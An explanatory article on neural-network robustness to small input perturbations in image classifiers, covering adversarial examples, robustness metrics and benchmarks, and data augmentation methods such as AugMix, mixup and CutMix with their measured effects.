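# Defending neural networks against small input perturbations: data augmentation, other defences, and the role of verification

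## Small input perturbations and how robustness to them is measured

Robustness to small input perturbations is the ability of a neural network to keep giving the correct answer when its input changes slightly. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets using examples. Most of the evidence on robustness comes from image classifiers. An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and outputs a score for each class, such as "panda" or "traffic light". The class with the highest score is its prediction. A classifier can label nearly every photograph in a test collection correctly but mislabel slightly altered copies that a person can hardly tell from the originals.

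Engineers deal with this weakness in two ways. They can strengthen the network to withstand more changes, most commonly by data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples to the training data. Or they can verify the network, which means proving how much change it already withstands, without modifying it. Papers on both approaches report percentages of "robust" inputs, but these are not all measures of the same thing.

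### Corruptions and adversarial examples

A corruption is a change to an input that arises without an attacker. For instance, photographs taken in poor light carry Gaussian noise, a fine random speckle that makes each pixel a little too bright or too dark. Impulse noise is coarser and occurs when bit errors turn scattered pixels the wrong colour. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) mentions a 2017 test in which Hosseini and colleagues used impulse noise to break Google's commercial image-recognition service.

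An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a network err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, using a calculation on the network itself to choose each direction, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look identical. A shift of 0.007 is roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes it as too small for a standard PNG file to save.

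A year before the panda example, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, constructed an image of this kind for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Many of these images also fooled other networks that they had trained separately, even on different data. More recently, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies this weakness in convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

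### The perturbation set, the margin and local robustness

To ask whether a network withstands "small" changes, one has to fix which changes count. The perturbation set is the collection of all changed versions of an input that the network is required to handle. Researchers usually define it by a distance. Write x for the original image, as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and x′ for a changed version. The perturbation set is then

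B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε },

where the radius ε is the size limit and the double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring how large a change is. Two norms dominate the literature. If the change to the individual values is δ₁, …, δₙ, then

ℓ∞ norm: the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|

ℓ2 norm: √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).

An ℓ∞ bound limits how much each pixel value can change but allows all of them to change at once. An ℓ2 bound limits the total change, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images.

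*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted the radii that have become customary. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm (eight of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range) and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes, the ℓ∞ radius is 4/255. A result under one norm does not carry over to the other, because each CIFAR-10 limit allows changes that the other excludes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. Shifting all of these values by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Shifting just one value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

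Now let s(x, k) be the score that the network computes for class k on input x, and let y be the correct class. The margin is the correct class's lead over its closest rival:

M(x) = s(x, y) − (the highest s(x, k) among the classes k other than y).

The prediction is correct when the margin is positive. The margin's size means little by itself, since multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the margin by ten without changing any prediction.

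A network is locally robust at x if it predicts the correct class everywhere in the perturbation set. With f(x′) for the predicted class on x′, that is

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x′) = y,

or, what comes to the same thing, the smallest margin over the whole of B(x, ε) is positive. An adversarial example is any x′ in the set that breaks this condition. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call the condition classification robustness, to separate it from related demands, for example that the network's output should move by no more than a fixed amount.

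Local robustness concerns one image and its surroundings, so it must be assessed separately for each image in the test set. The definition also assumes that the true label stays the same throughout those surroundings. Researchers choose ε small enough to make this plausible, but Casadio and colleagues point out that a dataset may contain ambiguous images for which a small change should alter the answer. A small ε also excludes some harmless changes. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values substantially but barely affects the content. Croce and colleagues therefore regard robustness within a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 radius as necessary but not sufficient.

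### Average-case and worst-case robustness

There are two ways to score a network on a collection of possible changes. One can draw changes at random and count how often the prediction is correct, or one can ask whether even the most harmful change leaves it correct. For corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich use the average:

average-case robustness = the probability that f(c(x)) = y,

where c is a corruption drawn according to roughly how often it occurs in the world. For adversarial examples the usual measure is

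worst-case robustness = the probability that f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x, ε).

In both formulas, the image x and its label y are drawn at random from the data. The formulas differ in the words "for every", which mean that an image counts as a failure if the network misclassifies even one of the astronomically many possible x′.

The two measures can give very different results. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then distorted the training images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, caused no errors. Changes designed against the same network, with an average size of 0.065, caused it to misclassify every image. In another comparison, the classifier still got 51% of the digits right under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which leaves them barely legible.

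A short calculation, based on an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, explains much of the gap. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the n input values, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who may change each value by ε can match the direction of every change to the sign of its weight, so the changes add up and the score moves by εmn. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel. The expected movement is then zero, and for weights of similar size a typical movement is about εm√n. The attacker's change is therefore about √n times as effective as random noise of the same size, which is about 28 times for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the reasoning to hold.

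A method can therefore improve average-case robustness but do little for the worst case. For example, other researchers had already got around Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against ℓ∞ attacks, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it made predictions substantially steadier on ImageNet-P, a benchmark of short image sequences that shift, tilt or brighten a little from frame to frame.

The word "robustness" can be misleading in this literature. Hendrycks and Dietterich complained in 2019 that many papers used it to mean only adversarial robustness. This usage persists. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2026 survey of twenty years of the field by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, defines robustness as resistance to an adversary and puts natural noise out of scope.

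### Certified, true and empirical accuracy

A defence aims to reduce the number of perturbations that cause errors by changing the network, its training or the system around it. An attack leaves the network unchanged and searches the perturbation set for an input on which the network errs. A verifier also leaves the network unchanged, but it analyses the entire perturbation set at once, and it ends with a proof that no such input exists, a counterexample, or no answer. Verification alone therefore does not make a network more robust. If the verifier fails to prove the desired property, developers can retrain the network, which may make it more robust, and then verify it again. Casadio and colleagues call this loop a "continuous verification cycle".

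Attacks and verifiers approach the same unknown number from opposite sides. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which the network is locally robust. Nobody can compute it for a large network in general. With ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbation sets the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, which means that no known method avoids a running time that explodes with the size of the problem in the worst case. So researchers report bounds:

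certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

Suppose a network correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 unperturbed test images, giving a clean accuracy of 90%. Attacks find adversarial examples for 350 of those 900, leaving 550 and an empirical robust accuracy of 55%. A verifier proves local robustness for 400 of these 550, so certified accuracy is 40%. The other 150 are undecided because the attacks found no adversarial examples for them and the verifier did not prove them robust. True robust accuracy therefore lies between 40% and 55%. A better attack can lower the upper bound and a better verifier can raise the lower one without any change to the network.

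The ordering holds only if every figure refers to the same network, test images, norm and ε, and if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies a non-robust input. Papers often break the first condition by quoting a certified accuracy at a small radius beside an empirical accuracy at a larger one, so the two figures are not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity.

The gap between proven robustness and robustness measured by attacks depends on the effort put into each. Proofs often establish much less robustness than a network has, especially if it was trained without regard to verification, so Croce and colleagues left certified accuracy out of their benchmark. A weak search for adversarial examples overestimates robustness. When Casadio and colleagues tested small two-layer networks on random points from the perturbation sets, more than 98% of the points satisfied the robustness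 properties. For ordinarily trained networks of that design, however, the verifier Marabou could prove local robustness on only 1.5% of test images of clothing and 0.5% of test images of traffic signs. Random sampling provides some evidence about what an average user will encounter, but almost none about the worst case.

### ImageNet-C, AutoAttack and RobustBench

ImageNet-C is the standard benchmark for average-case robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Some corruptions hide more than others, as fog does compared with a change in brightness, so they scored each one relative to a baseline, the early image network AlexNet. For each corruption, they added up a network's error rates over the five severities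 and divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, and lower is better.

Their 2019 results for ResNet-50, then a widely used network, show why mean corruption error must be reported alongside the clean error. On unchanged images, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, or 55% as many mistakes. Its mean corruption error was 76.7%, so its advantage over AlexNet was about half as large on corrupted images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that corruption added to the clean error, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet, although the later networks were better classifiers. Networks should not be trained on the benchmark's 15 test corruptions, because it is meant to measure how well they handle unfamiliar ones. This rule is particularly relevant to data augmentation.

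Most researchers begin measuring worst-case robustness with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Three use the network's internals, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only its outputs. They run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and none needs manual tuning. The lack of tuning is the main attraction, because an attack can fail for trivial reasons. For example, Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network whose scores were so large that the numerical signal guiding a common attack rounded to zero. When all the scores were divided by a constant, the predictions stayed the same, but the same attack measured the network's weakness much more accurately.

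Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded ten percentage points. These results don't establish that AutoAttack's own figures are exact, and Croce and Hein present it as the minimum test that a new defence should face.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on this test. It ranks image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, with separate tables for ℓ∞ perturbations, ℓ2 perturbations and corruptions. The corruption tables use plain average accuracy. The adversarial tables assume that the attacker knows the network completely, and if another attack reduces accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also records the lower figure. For example, the top CIFAR-10 entry of March 2021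 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack, which another attack reduced to 66.56%. Such figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, however many attacks are used. In 2026, Tekeste and colleagues still treat RobustBench and ImageNet-C as reference points, and they also ask for adaptive attacks, which evaluators design using knowledge of the particular defence.

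Evaluators need adaptive attacks to test the defences that RobustBench does not admit. Croce and colleagues exclude networks whose output does not respond to tiny input changes in a way that an attack can use, networks with random elements, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. These features often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. They knew of no standard test that worked reliably on such networks, so an evaluator has to build an attack for each one by hand.

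## Data augmentation with noise, transformations and image mixing

Data augmentation changes the training examples but not the network's design, so it is easy to try and to combine with other methods. For each small batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. With augmentation, the program first changes the images in the batch. The developer picks a family of changes that should not alter the correct label, such as small shifts or mirror images for photographs of animals. Each time an image comes up, the program applies a random change from this family and trains on the result with the original label. Over 200 passes through the data, the network is trained on up to 200 versions of every image.

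Write L(x, y) for the loss on image x with label y. Ordinary training minimises its average over the training images. Augmented training minimises the average of

E[ L(t(x), y) ],

where t is the randomly drawn change and E is the average over all draws. Because this is an average and not a maximum, augmentation aims at average-case robustness. Any protection against an attacker is a by-product.

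The developer also has to judge which changes preserve the label. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) note in *AugMix* that swapping the colours in a photograph of a bird can make it look like a different species. Training on that image with the old label teaches the network something false.

### Flips, noise, erasing and mixing

The simplest augmentations are flips and crops, which mirror an image left to right half of the time and then cut out a slightly shifted window. In most papers, "standard training" already includes both, so the reported gains from a new method are usually in addition to those from flips and crops.

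Gaussian noise augmentation adds an independent random number to every input value:

x′ = x + z, with each zᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The program then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) drew a new noise level at each training step, between 0 and 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and between 0 and 0.4 for ImageNet, so that their networks also trained on nearly clean images.

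Cutout hides part of the image. If m is a mask with the value 0 inside a randomly placed square and 1 elsewhere, then

x′ = m ⊙ x,

where ⊙ means multiplying position by position. The label stays the same, and the network has to recognise the object from what remains.

Mixup and CutMix combine two training images, a and b, and change the label to match. For this purpose a label is a list of class probabilities, with a 1 for the correct class. Mixup takes a weighted average of both the images and the labels:

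x′ = λxₐ + (1 − λ)x_b

y′ = λyₐ + (1 − λ)y_b,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a cat and a dog give a faint double exposure with the label "70% cat, 30% dog". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into the other:

x′ = m ⊙ xₐ + (1 − m) ⊙ x_b.

The labels mix as in mixup, but λ is the share of pixels from image a. A 16 × 16 patch covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, so the label becomes 75% for one class and 25% for the other.

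### RandAugment and AugMix

A developer who wants more variety can chain several operations, for example rotating an image, shearing it and reducing its number of colours, but choosing the operations and their strengths is difficult. AutoAugment, an early solution, searches automatically for the combination that gives the best clean accuracy, which takes a lot of computation. RandAugment instead picks a fixed number of operations at random from AutoAugment's list and applies them all at one shared strength, which leaves very little to tune. TrivialAugment is even simpler and applies a single random operation at a random strength.

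Long chains have a drawback, since after several operations the image may no longer look like anything. AugMix keeps the variety and limits the damage by blending the results of several short chains back into the original. For each training image x, the procedure is:

1. Build three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations at random strengths, and apply each chain to x. Call the results c₁, c₂ and c₃.
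2. Draw three random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, and form the mixture w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃.
3. Draw another random number v between 0 and 1, and blend the mixture with the original: x′ = vx + (1 − v)(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃).
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to get a second augmented image, x″.
5. Run the network on x, x′ and x″, which gives three lists of class probabilities, p, p′ and p″. Train on the usual loss for x plus a penalty for disagreement among the three lists.

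The penalty in step 5 is the consistency loss. With q for the average of the three lists, it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JS = ⅓ ( KL[p, q] + KL[p′, q] + KL[p″, q] ),

where KL[p, q] is the sum over all classes k of pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), a standard measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and on one augmented copy but only 0.6 on the other copy, and "dog" gets the rest, then JS is about 0.06. If all three lists agree, it is zero. The ordinary loss only requires the right answer, whereas this term also asks for the same confidence on each version.

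Hendrycks and colleagues removed parts of AugMix to see how much each contributes. They measured the error of a Wide ResNet, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Standard training gave an error of 26.9%. Random chains of operations alone reduced the error to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 14.7%. Chains with mixing but no consistency loss reached 13.1%, and the full method reached 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the random chains. More mixing does not always help, since applying AugMix on top of mixup raised the error to 13.3%.

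### Why augmentation makes a network steadier

For small Gaussian noise, a short calculation shows what augmentation does to the loss. Let g be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the n input values, and let H be the Hessian, the n × n table of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. For a small noise vector z, the second-order expansion is

L(x + z) ≈ L(x) + g·z + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ.

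Now average over the noise. Each zᵢ has mean zero, so the slope term disappears. The noise in different pixels is independent, so the average of zᵢzⱼ is zero when i and j differ, and it is σ² when they are equal. Only the diagonal of the Hessian is left:

E[L(x + z)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2)(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + Hₙₙ).

The sum in brackets is the trace of H. Training with small noise is therefore roughly the same as training without noise but with a penalty on the curvature of the loss around each training image. This penalty is lower when the loss responds less sharply to changes in the pixels.

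With two classes the penalty takes a more familiar form. Suppose that the margin is locally a straight-line function of the pixels, with slopes h, and that p is the probability the network gives the correct class. With the usual logarithmic loss, the penalty is then

(σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖h‖²,

where ‖h‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the slopes. Noise pushes the network towards a margin that changes slowly as the image changes. However, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the pressure mostly disappears once the network classifies an image confidently.

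The expansion is only a rough guide at the noise levels people use. Noise with σ = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 5.5, which is large enough for higher-order terms to matter. The calculation also doesn't cover rotations or AugMix.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, attempt a more general explanation. Training ends at a minimum, a setting of the weights at which the training loss is low. The minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move a little, and sharp if it rises quickly. Their argument begins with a correspondence between images and weights. Write s(x; θ) for the network's scores on image x with weights θ. Under certain conditions, for a small change δ to the image there is a change Δ to the weights with the same effect,

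s(x + δ; θ) = s(x; θ + Δ),

and the reverse also holds, with limits on how large the matching change has to be. Suppose next that an augmentation can produce every image within some distance γ of the original, and that training brings the loss to zero on all of them. By the correspondence, the loss must also be zero for all weights in some region around the trained ones. The minimum is then flat, and the region guaranteed to be flat grows with γ. Finally, they use an existing kind of bound on the loss under changed conditions. It consists of the training loss, a term for how much the new data differ from the old, and a complexity term that shrinks as the flat region widens.

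To test this, Yoo and Yoon trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each of five augmentations and measured how often each produced images close to the originals. AugMix often did. RandAugment and PixMix, which mixes training images with fractals and similar patterns, did so less often. DeepAugment and StyleAug, which alter images with a second neural network, almost never did. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix led to flatter minima on every measure in the study. They also reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.5% to 15.2% with AugMix, 19.7% with RandAugment and 10.6% with PixMix. The error was 31.9% with DeepAugment and 30.5% with StyleAug.

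These results fit the idea that an augmentation needs to cover the immediate neighbourhood of the original image, but they do not support Yoo and Yoon's further claim that denser coverage brings larger gains. PixMix covered the neighbourhood less densely than AugMix but had a lower error on all six of their corruption benchmarks. On ImageNet, AugMix again produced many nearby images but reduced the corruption error only from 69.37% to 69.34%. The theory also leaves out mixup and other methods that change the label, and no augmentation can reduce its term for the difference between old and new data, because that term compares the new data with the original training images.

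### Results on corrupted images

Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix with older methods on four network designs. To follow the benchmark's rule that test corruptions must be unfamiliar to the network, they removed from AugMix every operation that overlaps with a test corruption, including changes in contrast and brightness. Averaged over the four designs, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 29.0% with standard training, 23.5% with mixup and 12.5% with AugMix. Cutout and CutMix reduced the error on clean images, but their errors on CIFAR-10-C were 30.2% and 30.3%, slightly worse than standard training.

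AugMix also worked on full-sized photographs. It reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6% to 68.4% and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The 80.6% baseline is somewhat worse than the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich had measured for the same architecture, so part of the improvement may depend on the baseline. Adding images repainted in the style of other pictures lowered mean corruption error further, to 64.9%, but raised clean error to 25.2%.

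In RobustBench's corruption table, as of August 2025, a standard network classifies 73.46% of the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C correctly. Training with Gaussian noise in half of each batch gives 85.04%, but this overstates the method's benefit because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. AugMix reaches 89.09%. Two entries share the top score of 92.78%. One is an ensemble, a group of networks that vote, with 95% of the weights removed from each member. The other is NoisyMix, which combines AugMix and its consistency loss with mixup and noise, applied to the network's internal values as well as to the image. Networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 score between 76% and 83%, well below AugMix, so resistance to attacks and resistance to corruption only partly overlap.

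More recent work has raised accuracy slightly. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, combined artificial training images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator), style transfer (which repaints an image with the textures of a painting) and TrivialAugment. They compared this mixture with other methods, mostly on the same Wide ResNet. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The "dissimilar" column covers a second set of corruptions, which other researchers chose to be unlike those in CIFAR-10-C. TinyImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and fewer classes, and TinyImageNet-C is its corrupted test set.

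| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10, dissimilar corruptions | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 94.6 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 24.7 |
| Random erasing (similar to Cutout) | 95.9 | 72.9 | 78.4 | 26.4 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 96.6 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 30.3 |
| AugMix | 95.8 | 86.6 | 82.5 | 36.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 96.8 | 87.1 | 84.3 | 39.6 |
| NoisyMix | 96.7 | 92.4 | not reported | 40.9 |
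| Synthetic images, style transfer and TrivialAugment | 96.7 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 49.3 |
| The same with random erasing and noise | 96.5 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 48.4 |

None of the augmentations in the table reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. TrivialAugment, which needs little compute, already provides most of the benefit on this dataset, and NoisyMix does as well there as the new mixture. On TinyImageNet-C the mixture is more than eight points ahead. With longer training it reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 92.8% for NoisyMix. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for each setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The last method in the table gains 21 points on CIFAR-10-C but only 16 on the dissimilar corruptions, which suggests that researchers have partly fitted their methods to CIFAR-10-C over years of work on it.

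Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. They usually start from weights learned on a large dataset. Siedel and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on TinyImageNet. Its accuracy on TinyImageNet-C was 54.6% without the extra augmentations, 57.7% with TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise, and 62.0% with their mixture. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 87.9% to 88.5%. The gain on corrupted images was about seven points, compared with about 25 for the smaller network trained from scratch, because pretraining had already supplied much of the robustness. However, TinyImageNet's pictures come from ImageNet, which gives this transformer an unusual advantage. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) also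 describes fine-tuning large pretrained models as a substantial source of robustness. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still calls augmentation a dominant direction in work on corruption, and lists successors to AugMix that mix images by style, position or frequency.

### Learned models of natural variation

Hand-written operations can rotate or darken a photograph, but they can't convincingly cover a traffic sign in snow. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses a neural network to produce such changes. A model of natural variation is a function G(x, δ) that takes an image x and a short list of control values δ, and returns the same scene under other conditions. The developer trains G on examples of both conditions, for instance clear and snowy pictures, and then uses it to train the classifier. With randomly drawn controls, the classifier minimises the average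 of

E[ L(G(x, δ), y) ],

which is ordinary data augmentation with a learned change in place of a hand-written one. A stricter version tries several values of δ and trains on the one with the highest loss. In both cases the perturbation set consists of everything that G can produce from x. It can include large changes to the pixels that no small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball would contain, but it omits any condition that G has not learned to imitate. Robey's experiments include traffic signs, and they also test whether a model learned on one dataset can serve to train classifiers on another.

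Style transfer and synthetic images are related methods, but their benefits differ widely. The style transfer that Siedel and colleagues used runs a photograph and a painting through a fixed network, replaces the average and spread of each internal feature of the photograph with those of the painting, and turns the result back into an image. On CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, standard training gave 48.8% accuracy. Synthetic images alone raised this to 52.0%, style transfer alone to 62.3%, and TrivialAugment alone to 65.9%. All three together reached 71.6%. Siedel and colleagues suggest that style transfer replaces the unrealistic textures of synthetic images and makes the network rely on shapes instead.

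Yoo and Yoon, by contrast, found that StyleAug raised the error on ImageNet-C from 69.4% to 75.5%. DeepAugment, which distorts images by perturbing the internals of an image-to-image network, slightly increased the error on CIFAR-10-C but had the lowest error of their five methods on ImageNet-C, at 56.7%. Differences in how much the images were altered probably explain part of the disagreement. Siedel and colleagues repainted only a share of their images and tuned that share for each dataset, whereas StyleAug produced almost no images close to the originals. Learned augmentations also slow training. Style transfer with TrivialAugment made each pass through the data take about 2.7 times as long as standard training, roughly the same overhead as NoisyMix, which processes three images for every one.

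### Gains that do not transfer

Training on one corruption reliably helps with that corruption but may do nothing for another, even if the two look alike to a person. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained versions of ResNet-50 on distorted ImageNet pictures grouped into 16 everyday categories. Networks trained on one distortion consistently beat human observers on the same distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, fell to chance level (6.25% with 16 categories) on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount.

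Training that improves accuracy on some corruptions can reduce it on others. Yin and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested them on each corruption separately. The table gives some of their accuracies in per cent. For the last column, they trained a separate network for each test corruption, using all the other corruptions.

| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment | All other corruptions |
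|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 93.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 | 90.2 |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on images with shot noise, the grain seen in photographs taken in low light. It lowered accuracy by 25 points on low-contrast images and by 18 points on foggy ones. Average accuracy over all 15 corruptions still rose from 77% to 83%, so the average alone would not reveal these losses.

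Yin and colleagues explain this trade-off by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry edges and fine texture. A network can use both. When Yin and colleagues filtered ImageNet pictures until only vague blobs of colour remained, a network trained on them still classified more than 30% correctly. A network trained on high-frequency detail that people can barely see reached 50%. Gaussian noise is stronger in the high frequencies than natural images are, so a network trained with it learns to ignore fine detail and rely more on the slow variations, which fog and low contrast disturb. Consistent with this explanation, when the researchers added single wave patterns to test images, noise training helped greatly at high frequencies and hurt at the very lowest.

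To address low-frequency corruptions, Yin and colleagues trained on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as the fog corruption, but accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network cannot simply learn to ignore low frequencies because natural images carry most of their content there. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also treats low-frequency corruptions as the harder case. Frequency therefore explains the effects of noise training well, but it does not provide a method for choosing augmentations.

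Varied augmentations have worked better. AutoAugment, with its brightness and contrast operations removed, improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation and raised the average to 86%, although it was tuned only for clean accuracy. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) added wave patterns of different frequencies to AugMix's list of operations, which greatly reduced the network's sensitivity across all frequencies.

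The last column of the table shows that networks trained on all the other corruptions did well on the one left out, probably because CIFAR-10-C contains similar corruptions. A network trained on speckle noise and impulse noise has little left to learn about shot noise. Fog has fewer similar corruptions, and accuracy on it rose by only 0.6 points. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Geirhos and colleagues. Developers who know roughly which conditions a system will meet can expect augmentation to help, but a good average on 15 corruptions is weaker evidence that the system will handle a sixteenth of a different kind.

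### Weak protection against attackers

Random changes to an image almost never match the ones an attacker would choose. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument implies that if a score is an equally weighted sum of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, the worst change moves the score about 55 (√3072) times as far as a typical random change of the same size.

Suppose each value has a weight of 0.01, a separate coin toss moves each value up or down by 8/255, and the network is right as long as the score falls by less than 0.1. A typical random change moves the score by 0.017. A fall of 0.1 is almost six times as large, and a random draw produces one about once in 200 million tries. Training for 200 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 images involves only 10 million draws, so it would probably never produce a failure for the network to learn from. An attacker can cause the same fall by moving every value by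 0.0033, less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

Measurements on real networks are consistent with this reasoning. Yoo and Yoon attacked their networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in a direction that raises the loss while keeping it inside the perturbation set. Under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the error was 98.5% without the five augmentations and between 99.5% and 100% with them. Under ℓ2 attacks, AugMix reduced the error from 77.7% to 70.7% and PixMix reduced it to 65.2%, but DeepAugment and StyleAug raised it to about 91%. Even with PixMix, most images were still misclassified, and Yoo and Yoon note that they did not try more sophisticated attacks.

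Several papers had nevertheless reported that mixup, CutMix and similar methods improve adversarial robustness. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) noted that these papers had always combined the new method with classical augmentations such as flips and rotations, and had usually tried only one setting for the share of augmented images. It was therefore unclear what had improved robustness. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with five newer methods: mixup, CutMix, Cutout, images from a diffusion model, and manifold mixup, which blends the network's internal values instead of its inputs. They tested each method alone and with classical augmentation (flips, rotations and colour changes), at ten augmentation probabilities, and averaged three runs for each setting. They attacked the networks with PGD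 at very small radii, 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm.

On their own, mixup, manifold mixup and CutMix made the networks considerably easier to attack than networks trained without augmentation. Cutout made them slightly easier to attack, and generated images left robustness about the same. When combined with classical augmentation, all five methods made the networks more robust than no augmentation did. But classical augmentation alone brought a large improvement, while Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues describe the improvement from combining it with mixup, manifold mixup, CutMix or generated images as small. For these four methods, the gains from the combinations seem to have come mainly from the flips and rotations. The share of augmented images also affected robustness, especially when the newer methods were used alone. In that case, a larger share of mixup or CutMix images made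 the networks less robust.

Used on their own, CutMix and manifold mixup clearly improved clean accuracy even though they made the networks more vulnerable to attack. To find out why, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues sampled random points at a fixed small distance from each test image and counted how often the prediction changed. Networks whose predictions changed more often were also easier to attack. Mixup and CutMix images also tended to resemble patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people, and an attacker can exploit a network's reliance on such patterns. Both findings are correlations, so they make the explanation plausible but don't prove it.

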